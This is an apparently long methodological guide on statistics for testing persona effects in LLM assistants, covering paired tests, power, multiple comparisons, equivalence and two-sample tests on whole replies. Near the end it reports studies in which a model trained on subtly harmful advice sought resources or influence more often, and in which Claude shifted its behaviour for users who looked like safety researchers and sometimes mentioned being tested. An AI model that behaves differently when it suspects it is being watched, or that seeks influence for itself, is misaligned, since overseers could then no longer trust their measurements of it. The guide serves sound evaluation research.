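Fisher's exact test takes the total number of flags as fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing them between the arms would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. It suits small samples of unrelated replies. Like other unpaired tests, it would ignore the pairing in the tester's data and wrongly treat the five replies to a question as independent.

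McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two arms disagree. Suppose the tester had collected one reply per question and cue, and the judge had flagged only the tradesperson's reply on 24 questions and only the other reply on 12. If the cue made no difference, the 36 disagreements would split like 36 tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.065, and a common approximation gives 0.067. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.047.

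*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares many methods in simulations and recommends the mid-p version for sets of 15 to 100 questions. A tester who tries all three versions and reports the one with a p-value below 0.05 is no longer testing at the 5 per cent level.

With 200 questions, a paired t-test on the per-question differences gives nearly the same answer as the sign-flip test. For small sets of scores on a scale, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces each difference with its rank by size. This reduces the influence of extreme values, but the test no longer tests the average difference. The sign-flip test is a better match for a claim about how much the rate of condescension changes.

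A clustered bootstrap draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each one together, and recalculates the result thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated results gives a confidence interval. The method is flexible but unreliable with few questions. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 questions. In one example with 20 questions, 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference only 88 per cent of the time. Chandrahas's library attaches a bootstrap interval to every paired comparison, and these intervals may be too narrow when the question set is small.

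In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants recommend different brands to different buyers. They made 2,000 runs and correctly resampled whole prompts, but used only eight prompts, and only four for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All their intervals excluded zero, but resampling four prompts can produce only 35 different sets, and a sign-flip test with four differences can't give a p-value below 0.125 (2/16). Jack and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude result has thin support.

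A mixed model estimates the effect of the cue together with the variation between questions, jobs or names. It can handle gaps in the data and several cues at once. For yes-or-no scores, testers usually use a logistic version, which models the odds of a flag. The result depends on which kinds of variation the tester includes. Mandujano Reyes first allowed for differences between subjects, such as law and physics, but not between individual questions. The standard error was 1.57 points, about the same as with no pairing, and fell to 1.30 when the model included differences between questions.

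With five replies per question and cue, the model also has to let the effect of the cue vary between questions. Otherwise it treats the five replies as separate evidence about that effect, and the standard error is usually too small. When the data are weak, software can estimate this variation as exactly zero, which turns the mixed model into an ordinary regression without warning. Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem too. If the tester has one main comparison and complete data, the sign-flip test is easier to get right.

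### Questions, jobs and names as samples

The uncertainty of a result depends on which questions the claim covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of a report from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

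For example, if the tester's claim about her 4-point gap covers only these 200 questions, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between replies to the same question. With a correlation of 0.6, this variation makes up 40 per cent of the total variance, so the standard error is √0.4 × 1.5, about 1.0 point. The interval is roughly 2 to 6 points, which excludes zero. If her claim covers everyday advice questions in general, she must also allow for the different average that another 200 questions would have given. The standard error is then 2.1 points, and the interval includes zero.

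The same applies to jobs. Suppose the true gap varies across the tester's 20 pairs of jobs with a standard deviation of 6 points, because the assistant condescends more to roofers than to electricians. To generalise to other trades, she has to add this variation to the uncertainty from the questions:

√(2.1² + 6²/20) = 2.5 points.

With five pairs of jobs, the standard error would be 3.4 points. With only the plumber and the nurse, it would be 6.4, and adding more questions could never bring it below 6. She also couldn't estimate it from her data, because how much pairs vary can't be measured from one pair. A test that accounted only for variation among the 200 questions would give a standard error of 2.1 points, because it would leave out the variation between pairs.

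This was a weakness of *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, which used five names or conversations per persona. The study ran 144 tests at the 1 per cent level, and roughly 15 in each set of 48 were significant. Chance should produce only one or two significant results in 144 valid tests, so the number of tests can't explain the results. But the p-values don't show how many of the differences would reappear with five other names.

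The judge model and the wording of its prompt can also be treated as samples from the models and wordings that could have been used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the usual standard errors ignore variation from these choices. In applications to safety and ideology, they were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than standard errors that included such sources of variation.

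A developer testing one exact line of her system prompt can treat that line as fixed, but she still has to treat the test questions as a sample, unless her users will only ever ask those questions.

### How many questions

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear it four times out of five. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 0.30, the smallest gap the tester can reliably detect is

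2.8 × 0.30/√200 = 0.059,

or about 6 points. If the real gap is 4 points, she has only about a 47 per cent chance of a significant result. The observed gap would also have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a real gap of 4. To detect 4 points with 80 per cent power, she needs (2.8 × 0.30/0.04)², or about 440 questions.

Adding questions helps much more than adding replies. The table assumes the same correlation of 0.6 and the same variation in the cue's effect between questions.

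| Questions | Replies per question in each arm | Total replies per arm | Smallest detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 5.4 |
| 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 |

With 1,000 replies per arm, the tester would therefore get a more precise estimate of the difference by using 1,000 questions with one reply to each. Several replies per question are still useful if writing good questions takes a lot of work, or if she wants to know which questions cause the problem.

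The standard deviation has to come from a pilot or a similar study. In the code-editing experiment's pilot, for instance, it was 0.309 for the paired scores. Behaviours that almost always or almost never occur vary less, so small changes in them are easier to detect. In Kaplan's experiments, the smallest change that 30 questions could detect was about 3 points when a model gave the desired answer 95 per cent of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points when the rate was 85 or 63 per cent.

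The tester should aim to detect the smallest gap that would matter, rather than the gap she saw in the pilot. Pilot estimates are imprecise, and researchers tend to follow up on the largest ones. Kaplan chose one behaviour after a preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points, and found a drop of 12 when he repeated the test with new questions.

### Many personas and behaviours

A tester who runs enough comparisons will find a significant one by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four models with no real difference between them and tested all six pairs at the 5 per cent level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19 per cent of the simulations. The figure would have been 26 per cent for six independent tests, but these tests shared data because each model appeared in three pairs.

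When there are several personas, the tester can begin with a single test of whether any of them differ, such as a repeated-measures analysis of variance. In the same simulation, this test gave a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. To find out which personas or behaviours differ, she then needs to correct the individual p-values.

Suppose she has also scored six secondary behaviours. She lists them from the smallest p-value to the largest:

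| Behaviour | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the reason for the advice | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Recommends hiring a professional | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Adds a safety warning | 0.018 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Makes a joke | 0.039 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Asks a follow-up question | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Refuses | 0.64 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

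Holm's procedure divides 0.05 by the number of tests not yet decided, so the thresholds are 0.05/6, 0.05/5 and so on. The tester works through the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. This procedure keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. Only the first behaviour is significant here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold for each row by multiplying 0.05 by the row's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The tester finds the lowest row in the table whose p-value is within its threshold, then counts that row and every row above it as significant. Here, three behaviours are significant. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent. It suits a first search through many personas, where she will test the promising results again. Holm is better if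 she intends to publish each result as a finding.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison a researcher ran, including any left out of the write-up. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 pairs, although only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were of interest. Three of those eight gaps were not significant.

A permutation test needs more shuffles when there are more comparisons. With 999 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With 60 comparisons, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, so no gap could be significant, however large.

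Comparing two p-values is another common mistake. Suppose the gap between tradespeople and others is 5 points when the job is in the user's message (p = 0.02) and 3 points when it is in the system prompt (p = 0.16). These p-values don't show that position matters, because the two gaps differ by only 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is 3 points if the gaps vary independently. To test the effect of position, the tester should subtract one gap from the other for each question and test those differences the same way as before.

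### Choices fixed in advance

In the MMLU-Pro comparison, the choice of method affected which differences were significant. Of 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. When Mandujano Reyes switched from paired tests to a mixed model, one of the three was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Both analyses are defensible, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose whether to report that difference as significant.

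The tester should therefore write down her main analysis before she collects the replies. For her test, that means:

- the main comparison and behaviour, with the rubric and judge
- the questions, and the number of replies to each
- the rule for refusals and missing scores
- the statistical test and the correction for multiple comparisons.

If her claim about condescension will rest only on the main comparison, she can test that comparison at the 5 per cent level and correct for multiple comparisons among the secondary behaviours separately. She can explore the data afterwards, as long as she labels the results as exploratory and tests any surprising ones on new questions.

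The researcher has to choose the number of replies in advance because stopping early also creates false positives. If she tests after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, her chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

A tester can also check the whole procedure by collecting one arm twice and comparing the two sets of replies. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models. On one behaviour, the 95 per cent interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected when there is no real difference. If a tester finds differences much more often than that, she has probably treated related replies as independent, or the collection or scoring changed between the two sets.

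### Showing that two arms are alike

The tester's main result was a gap of 4 points with a p-value of 0.06. It would be wrong to report that the assistant treats tradespeople like everyone else, because the interval from −0.2 to 8.2 points includes gaps that many people would consider serious.

To support a claim that the scores are effectively the same, she needs an equivalence test. She first states a margin, the largest gap she would consider unimportant, say 5 points, or one reply in 20. She then tests whether the gap is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5 per cent level, and claims equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

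With a standard error of 2.1 points, the 90 per cent interval extends 3.5 points in each direction. An observed gap of 1 point would give an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, which is inside the margin. Her gap of 4 points gives an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, which extends beyond the margin, so she has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. In a much larger test, a gap of 2 points with an interval from 1 to 3 would be both significant and equivalent, meaning that the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

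Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With a margin of 3 points, she could not show it with her 200 questions even if the observed gap were exactly zero. She would need about 860 questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing it, assuming there is no real gap.

The margin should depend on what the gap would mean for users, and the tester has to set it before she sees the results. Otherwise she can choose one just wide enough to contain her interval. Kaplan instead reports the smallest margin that would contain the 90 per cent interval, and leaves readers to decide whether it is small enough. For the tester's gap, that margin would be ±7.5 points. Kaplan mentions ±5 points as a reference, but concedes that he did not set it before taking the measurements.

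A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and trained a copy only on correct advice. He then measured how often each model declined to seek extra resources or influence for itself. When the models reasoned before answering, the difference was −1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.2 to 1.4, inside a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice declined to do so 30 points less often.

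## Tests on whole responses, and tests that allow for rewording

The sign-flip test compares classifier scores, so it can find a difference only in the behaviour the classifier measures. If the assistant is equally respectful to plumbers and nurses but recommends cheaper products to plumbers, the condescension scores won't show it. A test that compares the text of the replies could detect this difference without a behaviour classifier. However, it doesn't show what changed, and with enough replies it will also detect harmless changes in wording.

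### Shuffling the replies

Rauba and colleagues call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis. The tester could apply it to her question about the stained carpet in four steps.

1. She collects 20 replies with the nurse cue and 20 with the plumber cue.
2. An embedding model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. She measures the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. She does this for all 190 pairs of nurse replies and for all 400 pairs of a nurse reply and a plumber reply.
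3. She measures how much these two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum.
4. She mixes the 40 replies, deals them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats steps 2 and 3. She does this 999 times. If 11 of the shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012.

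She has to shuffle the replies rather than the similarities, because each reply belongs to many pairs. One odd nurse reply lowers 19 of the 190 similarities within the nurse arm. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method that treated the similarities as interchangeable, and the 2025 paper corrected this.

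The procedure tests one question at a time, but the tester can test all 200 together by adding up their discrepancies and shuffling the replies within each question separately in every round. A small p-value means the cue changed the replies to at least some of the questions. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses a similar shuffle to combine tests of whether a judge can match answers to the persona that gave them. It warns against averaging the separate p-values, because the average is not a valid p-value.

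Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, measure similarity claim by claim, because two long replies can look alike overall and still contradict each other on one point. They split each reply into separate claims, have a model check whether the other reply supports each one, and use the share of supported claims as the similarity. They then compare the similarities within and between groups with a t-test that counts every pair as a separate observation, so two groups of ten replies give 190 observations. These aren't independent, a problem that shuffling the replies would avoid.

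The similarities within and between arms also need to be calculated from the same amount of text. Jack and colleagues found that lists of recommended brands overlapped less between personas than within one persona, by 0.12 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they built each list from five replies for the comparison within a persona and from ten for the comparison between personas. That difference alone can change the overlap, so the size of the persona effect is uncertain.

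### Eight roles and one health question

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to take on a role, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the replies much the same and four other roles to change them. The table shows the discrepancy for four of the models, with a dagger where the p-value was below 0.05.

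| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41† |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32† | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26† | 0.31† | 0.18 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28† | 0.28† | 0.30† | 0.19 |
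| Child | 0.27 | 0.33† | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The discrepancy is never close to zero, because two small samples always differ somewhat. A value of 0.2 means little without its p-value.

None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. The smaller models showed no such pattern overall, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that they are less robust. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, fitting the expected pattern at least as well as GPT-4. The paper recommends correcting p-values for the number of roles but does not do so.

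The results depend heavily on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the test with three other embedding models, all eight roles had a significant effect. The medical roles' effects were still small (0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child), but no longer compatible with chance. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance also made all eight significant. The paper describes its significance decisions as consistent across distance measures, but the decisions for the medical roles changed with the measure.

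These extra rejections may be correct. A model told to act as a doctor may well write "As your doctor, I would advise", which is a real change in the text. The researchers expected medical roles to make no difference, but that expectation could be wrong.

Long prompts can hide the effect of a persona cue. In a further experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens, no role made a significant difference at 800 or 900 tokens. A result from a short prompt may therefore not carry over to a product with a long system prompt, so testers should test the cue inside that prompt.

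### The kernel two-sample test

Statisticians have a more established test that also compares similarities within and between two samples. It uses a kernel, which is a function that scores how alike two observations are. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

average similarity within arm 1 + average similarity within arm 2 − 2 × average similarity between the arms.

If pairs of nurse replies have an average similarity of 0.84, pairs of plumber replies 0.82, and mixed pairs 0.80, the MMD is 0.84 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.06. The tester can get a p-value by shuffling the replies, as before.

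*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this test to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve them unaltered. A host may save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. The researchers compared only replies to the same prompt, and their kernel counted the positions where two replies had the same token or character. In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It flagged 11 of the 31 real services tested in summer 2024.

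The kernel determines what the test can detect. If it uses only a yes-or-no label for condescension, the MMD is the squared difference between the two flag rates, so the test is again just comparing scores. A kernel that checks whether two replies are identical could in principle detect any difference, but a small sample of long replies may not contain two identical ones. Gao and colleagues' kernel falls between these extremes, but it would be a poor choice for personas because it compares texts position by position. If one reply opens with "As a plumber," every later character shifts, and two otherwise identical replies hardly match.

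A large MMD doesn't always mean a large difference in quality. On a programming task, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a large MMD between them even though both did badly, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. Its power to detect quantization of a smaller model stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, the rate expected from false positives alone. The distance between the outputs of two copies of the same model could also be large, because providers run models with different software. A persona tester should therefore collect the responses for both arms from the same service, or the test may detect a difference between services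 instead of an effect of the cue.

### Training a classifier to guess the arm

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) developed another approach, which trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Applied to persona cues, the classifier predicts from a reply which cue was in the prompt, rather than scoring the reply for a behaviour.

The tester pools the 2,000 replies from her main arms and labels each with its arm. She trains the classifier on the replies to 100 questions, then uses it to predict the arm of each of the 1,000 replies to the other 100. If the cue makes no difference, the classifier should be right about half the time. If the replies were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and an accuracy of 56 per cent would be well above chance. The replies are not independent, so she should shuffle the arm labels within each of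 the 100 held-out questions and see how often the accuracy reaches 56 per cent. The check for leaked job information, in which a second model predicts the user's trade, works on the same principle but without the training.

*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) explains that the test is valid with any classifier. A bad classifier makes a real difference harder to find, but it doesn't produce extra false positives. The main drawback is that the test needs more data, since the replies used for training can't also count as evidence. For this reason, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls the method unsuitable for small samples. It adds that the method has low power because accuracy can take only a limited number of values.

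### Why a rejection doesn't identify the behaviour

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | a change in meaning, as the embedding model represents it | a change in tone that hardly affects the embedding |
| MMD with position matching | different wording, even with the same meaning | a small change among replies that already vary a lot |
| Trained classifier | any pattern it can learn from the training replies | a pattern too rare to learn from them |
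| Flag rates from a behaviour classifier | a change in that behaviour | everything else |

All three tests on whole responses start from the hypothesis that the two arms have the same distribution of replies. Rejecting it shows only that the distributions differ in some way. For example, if the assistant gives plumbers and nurses identical advice but begins half of its replies with "As a plumber" or "As a nurse", a trained classifier will easily tell the two arms apart. The result would be highly significant, but it would not be evidence of condescension.

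Masking the job titles removes that difference, but the classifier can still detect others, such as more bullet points. The tester can look at the replies the classifier classifies most confidently, form a hypothesis about what changed, and test it on new questions with a rubric written for that behaviour.

A non-significant result supports an equally narrow conclusion. Rauba and colleagues point out that their test finds only differences that show up in the similarity scores. An embedding represents mainly what a text is about, so "Blot it with cold water" and "Just blot it with cold water, even you can manage that" may get a high similarity. A test on embeddings therefore can't replace a behaviour classifier for detecting condescension.

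### "RA Fisher" and "R.A. Fisher"

Even when the tester has scored the right behaviour, a statistically significant difference may be no larger than the difference a trivial rewording would produce. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, showed this with a question about Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist who also supported eugenics. They told Llama 3 8B that "RA Fisher" was a statistician, asked whether he was great, and allowed only yes or no. They then asked a lightly reworded question about "R.A. Fisher". Across 168,700 replies to each version, the model answered yes about 87.0% of the time to the original question and 94.8% of the time to the reworded one, and the p-value was practically zero.

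The paper is inconsistent about the rewording. According to the introduction, only the full stops change, but in the results caption "Was he great?" also becomes "Was he a great man?" If the caption is correct, some of the gap may come from asking about Fisher's character, which is a less trivial change than punctuation.

By the standard formula for 80 per cent power, detecting a gap of 7.8 points takes about 210 replies to each version, far fewer than 168,700. At rates near 20 per cent, detecting a gap of one point takes about 25,000 to each version. Nearly any edit changes the probabilities a little, so a tester who collects enough replies can get a significant result from almost any edit. Adding "I am a plumber" to a question is also an edit, so a significant result may have nothing to do with plumbers.

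### Outside the range of harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues test whether the new prompt's rate lies within the range that harmless rewordings produce, rather than whether it exactly equals the original prompt's rate.

Suppose the tester measures how often the assistant recommends a professional cleaner in reply to the carpet question. Ten harmless rewordings without a persona give rates of 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 24, 26 and 27 per cent. The nurse cue gives 25 per cent and the plumber cue 31. If the original wording gave 22 per cent and each rate came from 5,000 replies, an ordinary test would find that both cues had a significant effect.

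Acharyya and colleagues' test uses the distance from the new prompt to the nearest harmless rewording:

T = the smallest of |p₁ − p′|, |p₂ − p′|, …, |pₘ − p′|,

where p′ is the rate for the new prompt and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for the m rewordings. For the nurse cue, T is 1 point (from 24 or 26 to 25). For the plumber cue, it is 4 points (from 27 to 31). The test rejects if T is larger than a threshold ε.

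To choose ε, they assume that the rates of harmless rewordings are spread evenly between a lowest value a and a highest value b. The hardest harmless prompt to recognise is one at the very edge of the range. The chance that a randomly chosen rewording lies more than ε from it is 1 − ε/(b − a), so the chance that all m do is

(1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ.

With a range of 9 points and ten rewordings, setting this to 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.3 points. The nurse cue is within the harmless range and the plumber cue is outside it. With only five rewordings, the threshold would be 4.1 points and the plumber cue would no longer be outside the range, even if the five included the rewording with the 27 per cent rate.

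This calculation treats the rates as known, but the tester has to estimate them. With 200 replies per wording, the 4-point difference between 31 and 27 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 replies per wording, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, but testing the ten rewordings and two persona prompts then takes 60,000 replies for a single question.

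The formal guarantee requires far more data. To allow for estimation error, Acharyya and colleagues add 2m/√r to their upper limit on the chance of a false positive, where m is the number of rewordings and r is the number of replies per wording. With ten rewordings, that term alone stays above 0.05 until r reaches 160,000. They note that such limits are loose, so the test may work with less data than the guarantee requires.

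The harmless set in the paper's own experiment combined forms of Fisher's name, the titles "Prof." and "Professor", "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". The new test largely stopped flagging the change from "RA" to "R.A.". It still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and with enough replies it also detected "geneticist", which is closer to the original. Generating roughly 20 million replies on one graphics processor took 100 hours and cost about $200. The same number from a large commercial model would cost much more.

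### A steady gap inside the range

A persona effect can matter even if it is no larger than the differences caused by harmless rewordings. In the example, the nurse and plumber rates differ by 6 points, while the rates for harmless rewordings differ by up to 9. The tester could try each cue with each of the ten rewordings and subtract the nurse's rate from the plumber's each time. If the gap is about 6 points with every wording, the wording doesn't explain it. If the gap is +15 with one wording and −5 with another, the average is a poor guide to how the assistant treats plumbers.

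The range test and the paired comparison can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The range test shows whether a cue changes the rate more than careless phrasing might, which helps a developer decide whether to worry about the cue. The paired comparison shows whether one group consistently gets different treatment. This is usually more relevant to a claim of bias, because even a small disadvantage matters if plumbers face it in every phrasing.

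### What limits the range test

The test works only for yes-or-no answers. Acharyya and colleagues also tried an ordinary energy-distance test on free text, using Gemma 2 2B's replies to requests to describe why Fisher was a great statistician. That test too often detected a difference in the replies when "RA" was changed to "R.A." in the request. They leave a version that allows for rewording to future work.

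A rule used by Gao and colleagues would not solve this problem for persona tests. They accepted two versions of each Llama model as legitimate, one at full precision and one at slightly lower precision, and flagged a service only if its replies differed significantly from both. This controls false positives but somewhat reduces power. A persona tester could similarly require a significant difference from every harmless rewording. With enough replies, however, each harmless rewording will differ significantly from all the others, so the persona prompt will too.

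Comparing distances avoids this problem. The tester can collect the same number of replies to each of 21 prompts, the persona prompt and 20 harmless rewordings, then find the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, using the MMD or any other measure. If the persona prompt were just another harmless rewording, it would have at most a 1/21 chance, or just under 5 per cent, of being the most isolated. This works for free text and doesn't require evenly spread rates, an assumption that Acharyya and colleagues' data contradict.

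Adding rewordings to the range test also makes it more likely to miss a real difference. Each estimated rate contains random error, so with more rewordings, there is a greater chance that one of the rates lands near the persona's rate by chance. If the total number of replies is fixed, more rewordings also mean fewer replies to each and larger errors.

Both methods depend on which changes the tester counts as harmless. Acharyya and colleagues included "Professor", though a title could reasonably affect whether someone seems great. Adding one eccentric rewording with a rate of 30 per cent brings the plumber cue back inside the range, while including only punctuation changes may make the range so narrow that every cue falls outside it. The set should include placebo cues as well as plain rewordings, and people who don't know the hypothesis should approve it before the tester collects any replies.

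## What recent tests have found

Recent experiments report persona effects ranging from almost nothing to a 26-point drop in exam scores. They also use very different cues, controls and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare without looking at each design.

### Famous researchers and their unknown twins

Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, adds a logged-in user's email address to the model's prompt. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude 280 user identities on tasks where identity should make no difference, and compared the results. In the main setting, each prompt contained an email address and a memory file with the user's name and either an employer or a job.

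The identities formed four groups of 70. Here is one from each:

| Group | Name | Employer or job | Email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Kyle Joffrion | student | Gmail |
| Famous AI people | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | MIRI |
| Unknown AI people | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI | MIRI |
| Famous people outside AI | Christian Klien | racing driver | Gmail |

Kyle Joffrion is an invented identity that appears in two groups. Comparing the two versions of him shows the effect of working at MIRI, an AI safety organisation. Comparing the MIRI version with Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, shows the effect of a name that the model may recognise. Every famous AI person had an unknown counterpart like this, and the athletes and actors show whether fame alone matters.

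The researchers also checked that the cue worked. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the user, it named specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous users, though it sometimes added that it might have the wrong person.

Claude then did four tasks, each with about 100 items, and gave one reply per item for each identity. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would act that way. It estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, and graded other replies from 1 to 10. It also answered borderline requests, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task, and the newer Sonnet 5 did the other three.

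For each identity, Zhong and colleagues calculated a shift by subtracting the general population's average score from the identity's average score on the same items. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of these shifts among the 70 ordinary users, derived from the published variance estimates.

| Outcome | Source of the score | Average shift for famous AI people | Spread among ordinary users |
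|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as predicted | Claude's own figure | −1.4 points | 0.6 |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | Claude's own figure | −1.5 points | 1.2 |
| Grade for another reply, out of 10 | Claude's own figure | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning before it stated its confidence | usage record | +4.0 points | 5.2 |
| Refusal of a borderline request | GPT-5.5 as judge | little change | 3.2 |

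These effects are small, but they are not due to chance. A drop of 0.11 in the average grade equals taking one point off one reply in nine. With 70 identities in each group, the standard error of the shift in confidence is only about 0.2 points. The researchers compared each identity's average, so they did not count thousands of replies as if each came from a different person.

The unknown twins produced smaller shifts than the famous researchers, in the same direction. In a repeat of the dilemma task with Claude's reasoning switched off, celebrities from outside AI raised its confidence by only 0.24 points. The employer therefore explains part of the shift, a recognised name in AI adds to it, and fame alone has very little effect.

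### Large shifts for a few people

Some individual names produced much larger shifts than the averages. The largest overall came from the name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. It lowered Claude's stated confidence by 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users, and raised the share of trials in which Claude reasoned before answering by 25 percentage points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall shifts. These results measure how a model reacts to a name and are not evidence about the person who has it.

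Some of the individual results are less secure. Claude treated borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often when they came from the Askell identity, but that figure averages two conditions. The drop was 11 points with her published email address and 3.3 points with an address the researchers made up from her name and employer. Ordinary users differed by about 3 points, so a test with only the made-up address would have given little reason to report a change. The published address may have been in Claude's training data, which would make it a stronger cue.

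### The model's own numbers and the judge's labels

Three of the outcomes are numbers that Claude itself gave, so no classifier error can affect them. But they are self-reports, and a fall in Claude's stated confidence from 90 to 85 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that Claude would act differently in the dilemma. Some replies also gave the probability of the opposite action, so the researchers subtracted every figure below 50 per cent from 100, and 20 became 80. This corrects the misreadings, but it would hide a real change from 55 to 45 per cent. The researchers published the unconverted figures too.

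GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply showed refusal or suspicion and whether it gave substantive help. Its input was the request and the reply, with clues to the user's identity removed, so a famous name couldn't directly affect its judgements. Differences between the replies could still affect its errors.

To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 25 random replies without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 24 replies for refusal and on 23 for each of the other two labels. The 95 per cent confidence interval for an agreement rate of 23 out of 25 is 75 to 98 per cent. The sample included only a handful of replies from each group, too few to compare the judge's error rates between groups. The shifts in confidence and grades are therefore better supported than the shifts in suspicion. The rubric counts every refusal as suspicious, so refusal and suspicion are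 not independent evidence.

Another judge, GPT-5.4 mini, searched Claude's reasoning for any mention of who the user was or of being tested, mainly for the identities with the most extreme shifts. Out of 14,066 trials, it flagged 118 for mentioning the user and 213 for mentioning a test. The researchers estimated from an audit that 94 per cent of the user flags were correct, but only 73 per cent of the test flags. All nine false alarms they found came from the grading task, where words such as "evaluate" and "score" referred to the grading itself, so the classifier erred more in one condition than in another.

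Claude's responses changed with the user's identity, but its visible reasoning hardly ever mentioned the user. For Claude and some other commercial models, though, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out such mentions.

### Stating the expertise instead

If famous names stand for expertise, a tester might try using job descriptions instead. Zhong and colleagues gave 32 invented employees of leading AI companies different jobs, such as maintaining servers or testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. The testing job lowered Claude's confidence by 3.8 points, more than the average famous name did.

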